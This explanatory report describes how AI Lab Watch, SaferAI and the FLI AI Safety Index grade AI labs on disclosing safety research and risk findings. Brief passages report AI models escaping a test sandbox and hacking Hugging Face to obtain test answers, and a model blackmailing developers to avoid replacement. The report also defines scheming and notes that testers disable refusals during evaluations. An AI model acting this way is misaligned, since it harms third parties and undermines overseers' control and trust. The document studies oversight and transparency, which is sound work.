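# How watchdog scorecards grade AI labs on publishing safety research and risk findings

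## The three scorecards and what openness about safety means

AI safety scorecards are public assessments in which people outside the AI industry grade the companies, known as labs, that build the most capable general-purpose models. Three projects have graded labs more than once: AI Lab Watch, the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman; the risk management ratings of SaferAI, a French nonprofit; and the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit in California. Each project grades labs partly on openness, meaning whether they publish their safety research (technical work intended to reduce harm from AI) and tell the public what they learn about the dangers of their own models.

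A lab knows its models better than anyone else because it trains them, tests them before release and uses some that the public never sees. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) describe a major gap between what labs and governments understand about the technology, and they expect it to grow if labs keep their strongest models for internal use. They write that reporting remains "almost entirely voluntary". That may be changing in the United States. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that a White House body has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. But most of what outsiders know about a model's dangers is still what its maker has chosen to tell them.

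### Tests, system cards and safety frameworks

Much of the evidence begins with a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model could help cause severe harm. Testers pick a danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and give the model tasks that stand in for steps an attacker would need to take. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out. Testers therefore work on drawing out the model's abilities, known as elicitation, for example by switching off its refusals or giving it software tools. A human uplift trial, which costs more, measures how much a model adds to the harm people could do without it. A lab can run these tests alone or bring in an external evaluator, a person or organization outside the company that tests the model or reviews the lab's own tests.

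Labs usually publish the results in a system card, a document released with a new model that reports its tests and safeguards. Some labs call it a "model card" instead.

A system card covers one model, whereas a safety framework is a lab's standing policy on which risks it tracks, the thresholds at which it acts and what it then does. In the SaferAI paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve labs with such a document. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. According to the SaferAI team, the core of a good framework is a set of if-then rules. If a measure of risk passes a threshold, the lab must have safeguards of a stated strength in place. If it cannot achieve them, it should stop developing or deploying the model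 until it can.

An outsider can compare the result in the system card with the threshold in the framework, but the comparison is often inconclusive because the threshold is vague or the published test has little bearing on it. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* gives an example involving o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. An independent analyst gave OpenAI credit for publishing its biological-risk tests, but could not tell from them whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk.

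### Four things a lab can be open about

Openness about safety covers at least four kinds of information, and a lab can be generous with one while guarding another.

Safety research is the easiest to share. Other developers can read it and borrow from it, and publishing it need not reveal anything awkward about a product on sale. One example is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, filters that screen what users send to a model and what the model produces to block dangerous content. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) mentions them among the constructive attempts to deal with extreme risks. Other examples are interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

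Risk findings are what a lab learns about the dangers of its own models from tests, incidents or internal use. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos system had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser. The system also wrote working exploits for them without human guidance, at a cost that could fall below $50 a run. Labs are less comfortable publishing such findings than a new research method, because the findings concern their own products and may alarm customers or officials. A lot can depend on how officials view a model's abilities. That June, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos, within days of its public release.

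An incident is a case where something has already gone wrong. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models, one of them unreleased, were responsible. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI's researchers were testing whether the models could carry out dangerous cyberattacks. They had turned off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then hacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

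OpenAI's first account left many questions unanswered, including how hard the sandbox was to escape and how long the company took to notice. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that the company had promised a technical report once its review was complete, but had given no date. The resulting report, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, includes a record of key technical events, a plan for securing the company's research systems, and OpenAI's conclusion that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. That is far more than existing state laws require, which is little beyond a date and a short summary, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that those laws covered the incident at all.

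Finally, a lab can be open about its policies and promises. Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, so when it retreated from an earlier commitment to pause in version 3.0, FLI could see the change and recommend that Anthropic reverse it. But Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment. This matters more now that several labs have loosened their pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the July 2026 Index as a sign that the labs' voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

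### Why a lab might fairly keep something back

Withholding can mean never publishing a safety result, publishing it late, or publishing it with important parts removed. This is sometimes the right decision, and *Incident reporting for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two reasons. A description of a security hole or a method of misuse is dangerous to publish until the problem is fixed, and some incident reports could help other developers build dangerous capabilities.

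In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two labs, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both labs reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". Neither will publish its methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The public knows about the finding and that the labs are hurrying to replace the affected cryptography in their own systems by mid-2027, but not how the models found the weaknesses. Few people would want the labs to publish instructions that others could follow, but outsiders cannot check whether the labs held back more than safety required.

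Trade secrets also complicate openness, because a full account of a test can reveal how a lab built a model or what it plans to release. Arnold and Llerena want stronger reporting rules, but they accept that concerns about leaked intellectual property and hazardous information are legitimate. They would let labs report in confidence, pool and anonymise some reports, and send a brief notice first when a detailed one would interfere with fixing the problem. This could work well for a government, but it does little for a scorecard built on public documents, because graders can't distinguish a confidential report that nobody mentions from no report at all.

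The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body that represents AI labs, argues that not every anomaly, near-miss or false alarm should trigger a formal report, and that voluntary channels suit the less serious ones better. It therefore has an interest in a high bar for formal reporting. Still, a lab that published every odd test result would make the serious ones harder to find.

Grading is difficult because outsiders often can't tell good reasons for silence from bad ones. If a system card contains no result for biological weapons, the lab may have skipped the test, disliked the result or judged the details too dangerous to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that because labs control what they disclose, its graders struggle to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and have to assume that official reports are truthful. It does not grade how much labs invest in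 protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because labs rarely disclose that investment.

AI Lab Watch faced the same obstacle. A reader objected that Google protects its systems better than OpenAI or Anthropic. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, shared the impression but knew of no objective criterion, based on public information, that would capture it. Arnold and Llerena note that as long as reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A grader who counted only bad news would add to this penalty for candour.

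### Who runs the scorecards

AI Lab Watch came first, in April 2024. Stein-Perlman described it at launch as "unincorporated, unfunded" and the work of one person, with help from a friend on the website. It lists actions that labs should take to avert extreme risks and records which labs take them. The original goal involved putting pressure on the labs through public attention. Weeks before the launch, Stein-Perlman concluded that the site would not get that attention, and released it largely to find out from readers whether to continue. Stein-Perlman told one reader that a scorecard that reached the public would need a credible organisation behind it, recognisable experts to do the scoring and less focus on existential risk, and that someone else would probably build one soon.

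The site did continue for a while. On 26 May 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) announced a replacement in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. Its content was redone from scratch, and it was designed by Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong. Stein-Perlman was lukewarm about the numbers and presented the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. The site was last updated on 15 September 2025, so it has nothing on the models and incidents of 2026.

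SaferAI, which started in 2023, is a larger operation. Its founder, Siméon Campos, said in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) that the ratings were meant to develop a clear standard for how companies handle risk. SaferAI also hopes the ratings will push labs to improve. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one lab commits to detailed thresholds or outside auditors, its rivals find it harder to dismiss such measures as impractical. Besides rating labs, SaferAI works on standards and has taken part in work on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

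Institutional and private funders in the AI safety field support SaferAI, but it does not publish a detailed list of them, according to its page on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants. One funder, Adam Gleave, is public on Manifund. He put most of a remaining grant budget of about $125,000 into SaferAI while warning that its leadership was inexperienced and that it had many projects. The undisclosed list is a weakness for an organisation that grades others partly on transparency, though it has no bearing on whether the ratings are accurate.

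SaferAI released its first ratings on 2 October 2024 and a second round on 17 July 2025. The paper by Stelling and colleagues extended the assessment to twelve labs in December 2025. SaferAI had updated its ratings again by July 2026.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the oldest and best known of the three. It dates from 2014, according to La Nación's *Empresas de IA no cumplen con estándares de seguridad, advierte informe* (2026), and its stated goal is to reduce large-scale risks from transformative technologies, especially AI. FLI takes donations, makes grants and campaigns on AI policy in the United States and Europe. It therefore has a stake in how the public sees the companies it assesses, which is one reason it matters that a panel of outside experts does the grading. Its president, Max Tegmark, told TIME in July 2025, in an article that Longterm Wiki reproduces, that the aim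 is for people to see easily which labs act on their words.

The Index comes out roughly twice a year. The first edition appeared in December 2024 and the second on 17 July 2025, the same day as SaferAI's second round, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) noted. FLI released the third on 2 December 2025 and the fourth in July 2026, with evidence collected up to 3 June. In early December 2026, the fourth was still the newest on FLI's website. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a product with a similar name, but it measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones and does not grade what labs publish.

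The three scorecards are not fully independent. FLI grades safety frameworks using indicators that SaferAI developed and evidence that SaferAI supplied. An indicator is a single item on which a scorecard gathers evidence or gives points. FLI's record of the labs' safety research builds on Stein-Perlman's list and adds later papers and labs that the list left out. FLI's panel does its own scoring, but an error or omission in the borrowed material can carry over into the Index.

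## AI Lab Watch: one assessor's checklist and a count of published papers

AI Lab Watch scores labs using a checklist that assigns points to actions. Stein-Perlman searched for public evidence that each lab takes these actions and turned the results into percentages. He also made a separate list of the labs' safety papers. FLI extended this list, and its panel sees the resulting publication count as part of the evidence for one of the Index's six domain grades.

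### The 2024 version and its replacement

The first version, from April 2024, had categories for risk assessment, training, deployment, security, internal governance and alignment, meaning research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Each category had several criteria, each worth a share of the category's points. One early reader reported that about 20% of the internal governance points were for avoiding non-disparagement agreements, which stop former employees from criticising a company, and 30% were for whistleblower policies.

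Some criteria required judging how fully a lab had met them. One gave credit for letting outsiders test models for dangerous capabilities. In the discussion under *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman warned against giving Google DeepMind too much credit for the access it gave the UK's AI Safety Institute. The testers apparently got only a version of the model with its safety training and filters in place, which makes it hard to tell what the model could do without them.

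Stein-Perlman reports in *Questions for labs* that he also sent questions to several labs, many about practices on which he had found no public information. A week later, only one person had replied, in a personal capacity and without answering any of the questions. The scorecard therefore relies on public information, and a lab gets no credit for good practices it doesn't disclose.

The 2024 version had no separate row for transparency. A reader suggested adding one that would cover, among other things, whether a lab reports bad news about safety, such as negative research results, or only new ideas and successes. Stein-Perlman was interested but wanted criteria that an outsider could check objectively.

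The 2025 replacement does have a category for sharing information about risks. It covers seven labs in seven categories, and on 13 July 2025 AI Lab Watch showed these scores:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
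| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prep for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk info sharing | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Weighted score** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

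"Scheming" here means an AI system pretending to share its developers' goals while undermining safety measures to gain power. "Extreme security" means protecting a model's weights and code even from the most capable state hackers.

Stein-Perlman calculates a lab's overall score in two steps. First, he multiplies the lab's score on each criterion in a category by the criterion's weight and adds up the results, which gives the percentage in one cell of the table. He then weights and adds the category percentages in the same way. For Anthropic, the sum is 0.27 × 44 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.14 × 68 + 0.12 × 12 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.08 × 35 + 0.06 × 14, which comes to 27.5. The site shows 27%, and the small difference is due to rounding in the cells.

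Stein-Perlman weights each subject by how much it currently matters for safety and how much the criteria reveal about it. A low weight can mean that he thinks the subject is less important or that public information is a poor guide to how well labs handle it.

### Research sharing and risk information

Two categories concern openness. Under "boosting safety research", Stein-Perlman wants labs to do safety research on extreme risks, publish it so that other labs can use it, give outside safety researchers deep access to models, and mentor them. In *What AI companies should do*, he calls safety research a public good because it can make powerful AI safer even if a different lab builds that AI.

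In *AI labs can boost external safety research*, Stein-Perlman lists several forms of deep access: using a model before its release, training it further (fine-tuning), using versions without refusals or content filters, and viewing the model's internal activity. An outside researcher may need several of these to find out whether a model has hidden dangerous abilities. Stein-Perlman also wants labs to release research materials and give researchers free credits for using their models.

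Anthropic's 68% for boosting safety research is the highest score in the table. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) covers a similar area and gives examples of such practices. Anthropic had given Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an independent safety organisation, the same access as an employee. It also ran its own fellowship and supplied many mentors to MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers. OpenAI offered the public a fine-tuning service. Meta and DeepSeek had released the weights of their most advanced models, so anyone could download, inspect and modify them, while Google DeepMind and xAI had released weights only for less advanced models.

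DeepSeek's 8% suggests that Stein-Perlman gives little credit for open weights alone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more generous, describing the open models of Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral as providing "de facto deep access". Both positions are defensible. Researchers can do almost anything with a downloadable model, but a company may release one for commercial reasons and do no safety research.

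Under "risk info sharing", Stein-Perlman wants labs to share information on incidents, risks and what their models can do. He thinks they should keep some capabilities research, meaning work on making models more powerful, to themselves. Risk info sharing is the category closest to what the first section called risk findings, and it has a weight of only 8%.

The labs rank in a different order on risk information, and none scores above 35%. Google DeepMind is second on safety research, with 56%, but scores 13% on risk information, less than half the 28% scored by xAI, which has zero on safety research. Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek all have zero on risk information, although each earned something for research. A lab's record of publishing research is therefore a poor guide to how much it tells the public about its own models, which fits the idea that labs find it easier to share methods than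 bad news.

xAI's 28% is puzzling. That spring Stein-Perlman had written that the company ran no dangerous-capability evaluations, and its score for risk assessment is 1%. The points for sharing information presumably came from something other than test results.

Openness also has more influence on the overall scores than its weight suggests. The two categories make up 22% of the weight, but they supply 12.3 of Anthropic's 27.5 points, 8.9 of Google DeepMind's 21.0, 7.7 of OpenAI's 17.4 and 3.9 of Meta's 4.6. Most labs scored so badly on scheming, misuse and security that helping other researchers was one of the few ways they earned many points. Meta's overall score of 5% therefore mostly reflects its research and outreach rather than how safely it builds models.

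### Stein-Perlman's doubts about the numbers

Stein-Perlman says on the site that he endorses "the words more than the numbers" and that the weights and the scores on particular criteria are largely judgement calls. The criteria also leave out some important things that are hard to measure. When he announced the new version, a reader asked why the site displayed so many numbers if he didn't feel good about them. Stein-Perlman answered that they were much better than nothing, better than any existing substitute, and conveyed a lot of real information that a more cautious design would not. One of the site's designers defended the numbers by saying that without a table, visitors would face a huge amount of prose and wouldn't know where to look.

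Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. The site's method implies that a lab scoring 50% has earned half the points Stein-Perlman would give for doing everything on his list. It doesn't mean that the lab is half safe or has halved any risk. The score also doesn't show what the lab did, because different combinations of criteria can produce the same figure.

The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. If all seven categories had equal weight, Anthropic would score 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%, the same order as before. Meta and xAI would tie at 4%, with Microsoft at 3% and DeepSeek at 1%. A single misjudged category score would change the top places only if the mistake were large. For example, OpenAI would need about 63% for boosting safety research, instead of 37%, to tie with Google DeepMind overall. The bottom four labs' scores are so close that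 their order means little.

These checks deal with the weights and with isolated mistakes, but they can't correct for a consistent bias in how one person reads the evidence. Stein-Perlman chose the criteria, gathered the information and awarded the points himself, so there are no scores from another assessor to compare with his.

The scores are also old. In February 2026, seven months after the scores in the table, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research set up by the UK AI Security Institute. That commitment would be relevant to "boosting safety research".

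### AI Safety Claims

A lab can publish many test results without showing that its model is safe. Stein-Perlman examined this problem on a companion site, AI Safety Claims, which he launched unfinished in the spring of 2025. He compared each lab's conclusions about its models' dangerous capabilities with the evidence in its system cards. As far as he knew, almost nobody else was doing this. In the launch announcement, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, he reviewed each company's latest card and pointed out problems.

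His main argument, in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* from the same year, is that labs usually fail to explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate that a model is not dangerous. They also draw out less of a model's ability than a determined user could, and publish too little for outsiders to judge how much less.

OpenAI's report on o3, a 2025 model, illustrates the lack of explanation. OpenAI concluded that its models could not yet meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, but were on the verge of being able to. It published four tests. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI called the test nearly saturated, meaning it was becoming too easy to distinguish between strong models. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. Stein-Perlman thought these results pointed towards dangerous ability, and OpenAI did not describe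 any result that would have led it to conclude that its models had reached that point.

Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice biology and chemistry tests, but no human scores for comparison. The company's conclusion seemed to depend on open-ended tests, but it did not share their details. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on three simulated computer networks and reported only that the model generally did better than an earlier one. Since the earlier model had broken into two of the three networks, Stein-Perlman inferred that the new one must have done very well.

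Weak elicitation can be easier to demonstrate, because someone else can repeat the test. Meta once concluded from low scores that its language models were unlikely to disrupt computer security. When other researchers let the model reason step by step and use software tools, its score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts that the model was not dangerous, but Meta's low score was not evidence of that.

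In another comparison, Anthropic ran part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and measured 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for the model before it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had previously measured 0.51 for that older model. The difference between the two testers' scores was ten times the difference between the two models' scores. Anthropic wrote that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in infrastructure. Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic had done less to draw out the model's abilities, but acknowledged that there might be a good reason and wanted Anthropic to give it.

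A model's result also depends on how many attempts it gets. A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model managed it once in ten tries, because developers could probably improve an unreliable ability. It later allowed only one attempt on its AI research tasks. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then revised it to about 0.72 after allowing for several attempts.

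One of Stein-Perlman's smaller examples is more directly about withholding information. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said the model had saturated LAB-Bench, a biology test, so the test could no longer rule out dangerous ability. In its report on Claude 4, Anthropic said the models were below the test's threshold but did not repeat the warning. Someone who read only the later report would have found the result more reassuring than Anthropic had recently considered such results.

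Stein-Perlman calls his examples cherry-picked and thinks public information does not permit a systematic analysis. The method also disadvantages candid labs. Anthropic gave enough detail about RE-Bench for an outsider to find the discrepancy. xAI, by contrast, had no tests to criticise and had missed its own three-month deadline for updating its safety policy.

He was also unsure how much any of this mattered, since he did not expect test results to greatly affect what labs did with their models. Even so, AI Safety Claims sets a higher standard for published risk findings than a checklist does, because it requires a lab to publish the result, the reasoning that leads from the result to the conclusion, and what would have changed that conclusion.

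### The publication count

Stein-Perlman's other measure of openness is a count of published papers, not a percentage. He writes in *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* that he hoped to inform people about labs' research and encourage labs to publish more. A lab that publishes a useful safety method does the work while its competitors share the benefit, so public credit might make publishing more worthwhile.

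The Future of Life Institute uses an extended version of the list. It includes work that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misuse or from AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. Interpretability, scalable oversight and evaluations of dangerous capabilities qualify. The list also includes unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. Code, data, model weights and other substantial outputs can count too, though labs almost always release them with a paper. The list excludes research on making models more capable, papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and system cards.

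Stein-Perlman's entries run to July 2025. FLI added work released up to 31 May 2026 and entries for five labs he had not covered. The last column of the table is calculated from FLI's figures, with the count for the first five months of 2026 multiplied by 12/5 to give an annual rate.

| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to 31 May | Total | 2026 at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 | 19.2 |
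| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 | 16.8 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 | 12.0 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 7.2 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.4 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All nine** | **22** | **40** | **41** | **24** | **127** | **57.6** |

The count for 2026 so far is 24 publications, compared with 41 in all of 2025, but the yearly rate is well above 2025's. At that rate, Anthropic would finish the year with about 19, close to its 20 in 2025 and well above its 11 in 2024. OpenAI would return to its 2024 figure of 12 after falling to 9 in 2025. Google DeepMind would reach about 17, compared with 9 in 2025 and 11 in 2024, and Meta would go from 1 in 2025 to 7.

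These projections are unreliable because they are based on so few papers. One extra paper before the end of May adds 2.4 to a lab's projected yearly total. Even if Google DeepMind published at a steady underlying rate and only the timing of individual papers was random, seven papers in five months would be compatible with a rate of about 7 to 35 a year, so its apparent jump could easily be chance. Papers also tend to bunch around conference deadlines, so January to May may not be typical of the whole year.

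### What can distort the count

The change of compiler is a more serious problem for anyone looking for a trend. For Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, Stein-Perlman's list covers 2023, 2024 and the first part of 2025, and FLI's additions cover everything since. If FLI's staff are a little more generous about what counts, the labs will appear to publish more in 2026 even if their output hasn't changed. Stein-Perlman described his choices as somewhat inconsistent and more selective than those of the researchers whose spreadsheet he had partly built on, so another compiler would have had trouble reproducing his decisions exactly. At the time he also called his spreadsheet "currently unreliable" and asked readers to report mistakes.

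An earlier count, *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In the discussion of the report, one reader checked the field he knew best, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out in detail how a model computes its answers. He found that the report had missed about half of Google DeepMind's work in that field.

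The definition of safety research can change the count much more than careless searching does. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) drew on 1,178 papers about safety and reliability from a collection of 9,439 on generative AI. That figure is not directly comparable with FLI's 127, because it covers a longer period and includes work from outside the labs. But "reliability" also covers much work that Stein-Perlman would leave out. Meta, for example, publishes dozens of papers that it describes as alignment research, and a compiler who accepted that label would give it far more than nine.

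The count also doesn't adjust for lab size. Stein-Perlman thinks a smaller lab deserves more credit for the same output, but found the labs' size too hard to measure. If one lab published 20 papers with 100 safety researchers and another published 10 with 25, the second would have published twice as many papers per researcher, but the table would show it with half as many papers.

The count leaves out quality for a similar reason. Stein-Perlman planned to have safety researchers score every paper to compare the value of labs' work, but he gave up, mostly because he expected scorers to be hard to find. As a result, a minor paper counts as much as one that opens up a new field, and a team can raise its total by splitting a project into several papers. He also thinks most of the credit for good research belongs to the researchers rather than their labs, and that the value of a lab's output mainly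 shows whether good researchers want to work there.

Stein-Perlman mostly left out papers that labs wrote with external researchers, including those that came out of MATS, and called this omission "pretty bad". The scorecard gives labs points for boosting safety research by mentoring outside researchers, yet the publication count leaves out most of the resulting papers. Anthropic may lose more from this than most labs because it has many mentors. FLI's definition of the indicator contains no rule on such collaborations.

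The rule for crediting shared papers can change which organisation comes first. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* analysed papers accepted at machine-learning venues. Assigning each paper to the organisation that led the work gave MATS 48, the Canadian institute Mila 46 and Google DeepMind 42, but industry labs dominated when the count included every author's organisation. The analysis leaves out the preprints, reports and blog posts in which much safety research appears.

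### Work that labs do not release

The count excludes system cards, so it leaves out many of the risk findings that labs publish. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in 2025, its system card devoted about 30 pages to alignment, including a few lines on a test in which the model blackmailed developers who were trying to replace it. The public learned of the problem from the system card, which could not add to Anthropic's publication count. Anthropic later published a separate study of such behaviour, which is the sort of work the list includes.

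A count of zero means that the compilers found no qualifying public work. A lab could have a busy safety team and still get a zero. FLI, for example, credits Z.ai with some safety research that the company has built into its products, but lists no publications by it.

Readers also can't use the count to work out how much research a lab withholds. The number of papers a lab publishes depends on how many studies it completes and what share of them it releases, and outsiders know only the result. Suppose one lab finishes ten studies and publishes all of them, while another finishes forty and publishes only the ten most flattering. Both get a count of ten. OpenAI's total fell from 12 in 2024 to 9 in 2025. The company may have done less safety research, become stricter about publication, moved some work into collaborations or had a slower year, and readers can't tell which from the table.

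Delay is just as hard to detect. If a lab finished a worrying study in 2024 and released it in 2026, the paper would count toward the 2026 total, and the lab would appear to have become more open that year. Stein-Perlman writes that labs add value by paying researchers and giving them powerful models, and subtract it by "making them publish less". But he can't measure that loss from a list of published papers.

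Medical researchers partly address this problem by registering clinical trials before the trials begin, so that others can later look for the ones whose results never appeared. Stein-Perlman and FLI have no equivalent list of the safety studies that labs have started.

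## SaferAI: scoring what labs promise in their safety frameworks

Since its second round of ratings, SaferAI has scored labs only on the commitments in their written safety frameworks. It no longer counts system cards, research papers or a lab's actual behaviour. On openness, the ratings therefore measure how firmly a lab has promised to report its risk findings, which may differ from how much it reports.

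### From a sentence in a framework to a score

The assessors apply 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria form four groups, each worth a quarter of the total score. Risk identification covers how a lab finds and describes dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the lab will accept and the thresholds at which it must act. Risk treatment covers security, safeguards and monitoring. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who checks them and what the lab tells outsiders.

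Each framework scores 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. Zero means that the framework does not mention the subject, 50% means that it covers the subject moderately well but leaves important gaps, and 100% means that its coverage is exemplary. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency. Stelling and colleagues publish a score for each of the 780 pairs of lab and criterion, with supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

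Amazon, for example, got 10% for publishing risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI system could contribute to a particular harm. The assessors found that Amazon promised to work with governments and other experts on possible threats but didn't describe the steps. They suggested that Amazon publish an explanation of how its models could help someone build a weapon.

Anthropic's score for promising to share test results shows how one criterion contributes to the overall score. Anthropic scored 90% on promising to share results and 0% on promising not to interfere with what external evaluators report. These two criteria make up 85% and 15% of a group on the transparency of evaluation results, so Anthropic scored 76.5% for the group (0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 0). The group makes up a tenth of continuous monitoring, which makes up half of risk treatment, which makes up a quarter of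 the total. The promise to share results therefore adds just under one point (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.85 × 90) to Anthropic's overall score of 34%.

In a few places, SaferAI takes the higher of two scores instead of their average, so a lab that says little about its own checks can still get full marks if it commits to having outsiders do them properly.

### The criteria on disclosure

Six criteria deal directly with disclosure. The table gives each lab's score and, in the top row, each criterion's share of the total, calculated from SaferAI's weights.

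| Lab | Publishes risk models | Shares test results | Leaves external findings alone | Reports its risks | Reports its governance | Informs peers and governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Share of total score* | *4.0%* | *1.06%* | *0.19%* | *0.42%* | *0.42%* | *0.42%* |
| Anthropic | 25% | 90% | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 75% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| G42 | 10% | 25% | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
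| Meta | 50% | 25% | 0% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 50% | 0% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 75% | 0% | 75% | 90% | 10% |
| Amazon | 10% | 25% | 0% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| xAI | 50% | 25% | 0% | 75% | 10% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Cohere | 10% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 10% | 25% |

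Meta and xAI score highest for publishing risk models. Meta's framework gives a threat scenario for each catastrophe Meta wants to prevent, such as an AI system that breaks into a well-protected corporate network without human help. xAI's framework lists five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. Neither lab scores above 50%, partly because the criterion also requires labs to disclose their methods, the experts involved and the scenarios they decided not to prioritise.

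Anthropic earned its 90% for sharing test results by promising summaries to the public, its staff, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. It also promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its standard for less dangerous models. OpenAI promised to publish results for "major deployments", but not to alert anyone if a model reached its highest danger level. Microsoft promised to publish information about each model's capabilities and limitations. Google DeepMind made no commitment to tell the public, and wrote only that it aims to inform "appropriate government authorities" when a model reaches a critical level and poses a material risk to public safety.

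All twelve labs score zero on committing to let external evaluators write their reports independently. Without that commitment, a lab can hire outside testers and still influence which of their findings the public reads. This criterion comes closest to addressing whether labs withhold findings, but meeting it in full would add less than 0.2 points to a lab's overall score.

OpenAI scored 75% on reporting risks for promising to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each danger it tracks, and its reasons for releasing a model. Microsoft earned the same score for promising to publish its evaluations and each model's risk classification. xAI also got 75%, though the evidence Stelling and colleagues cite is mainly that it names the risks it covers. Google DeepMind names the abilities it tracks but does not commit to publishing system cards.

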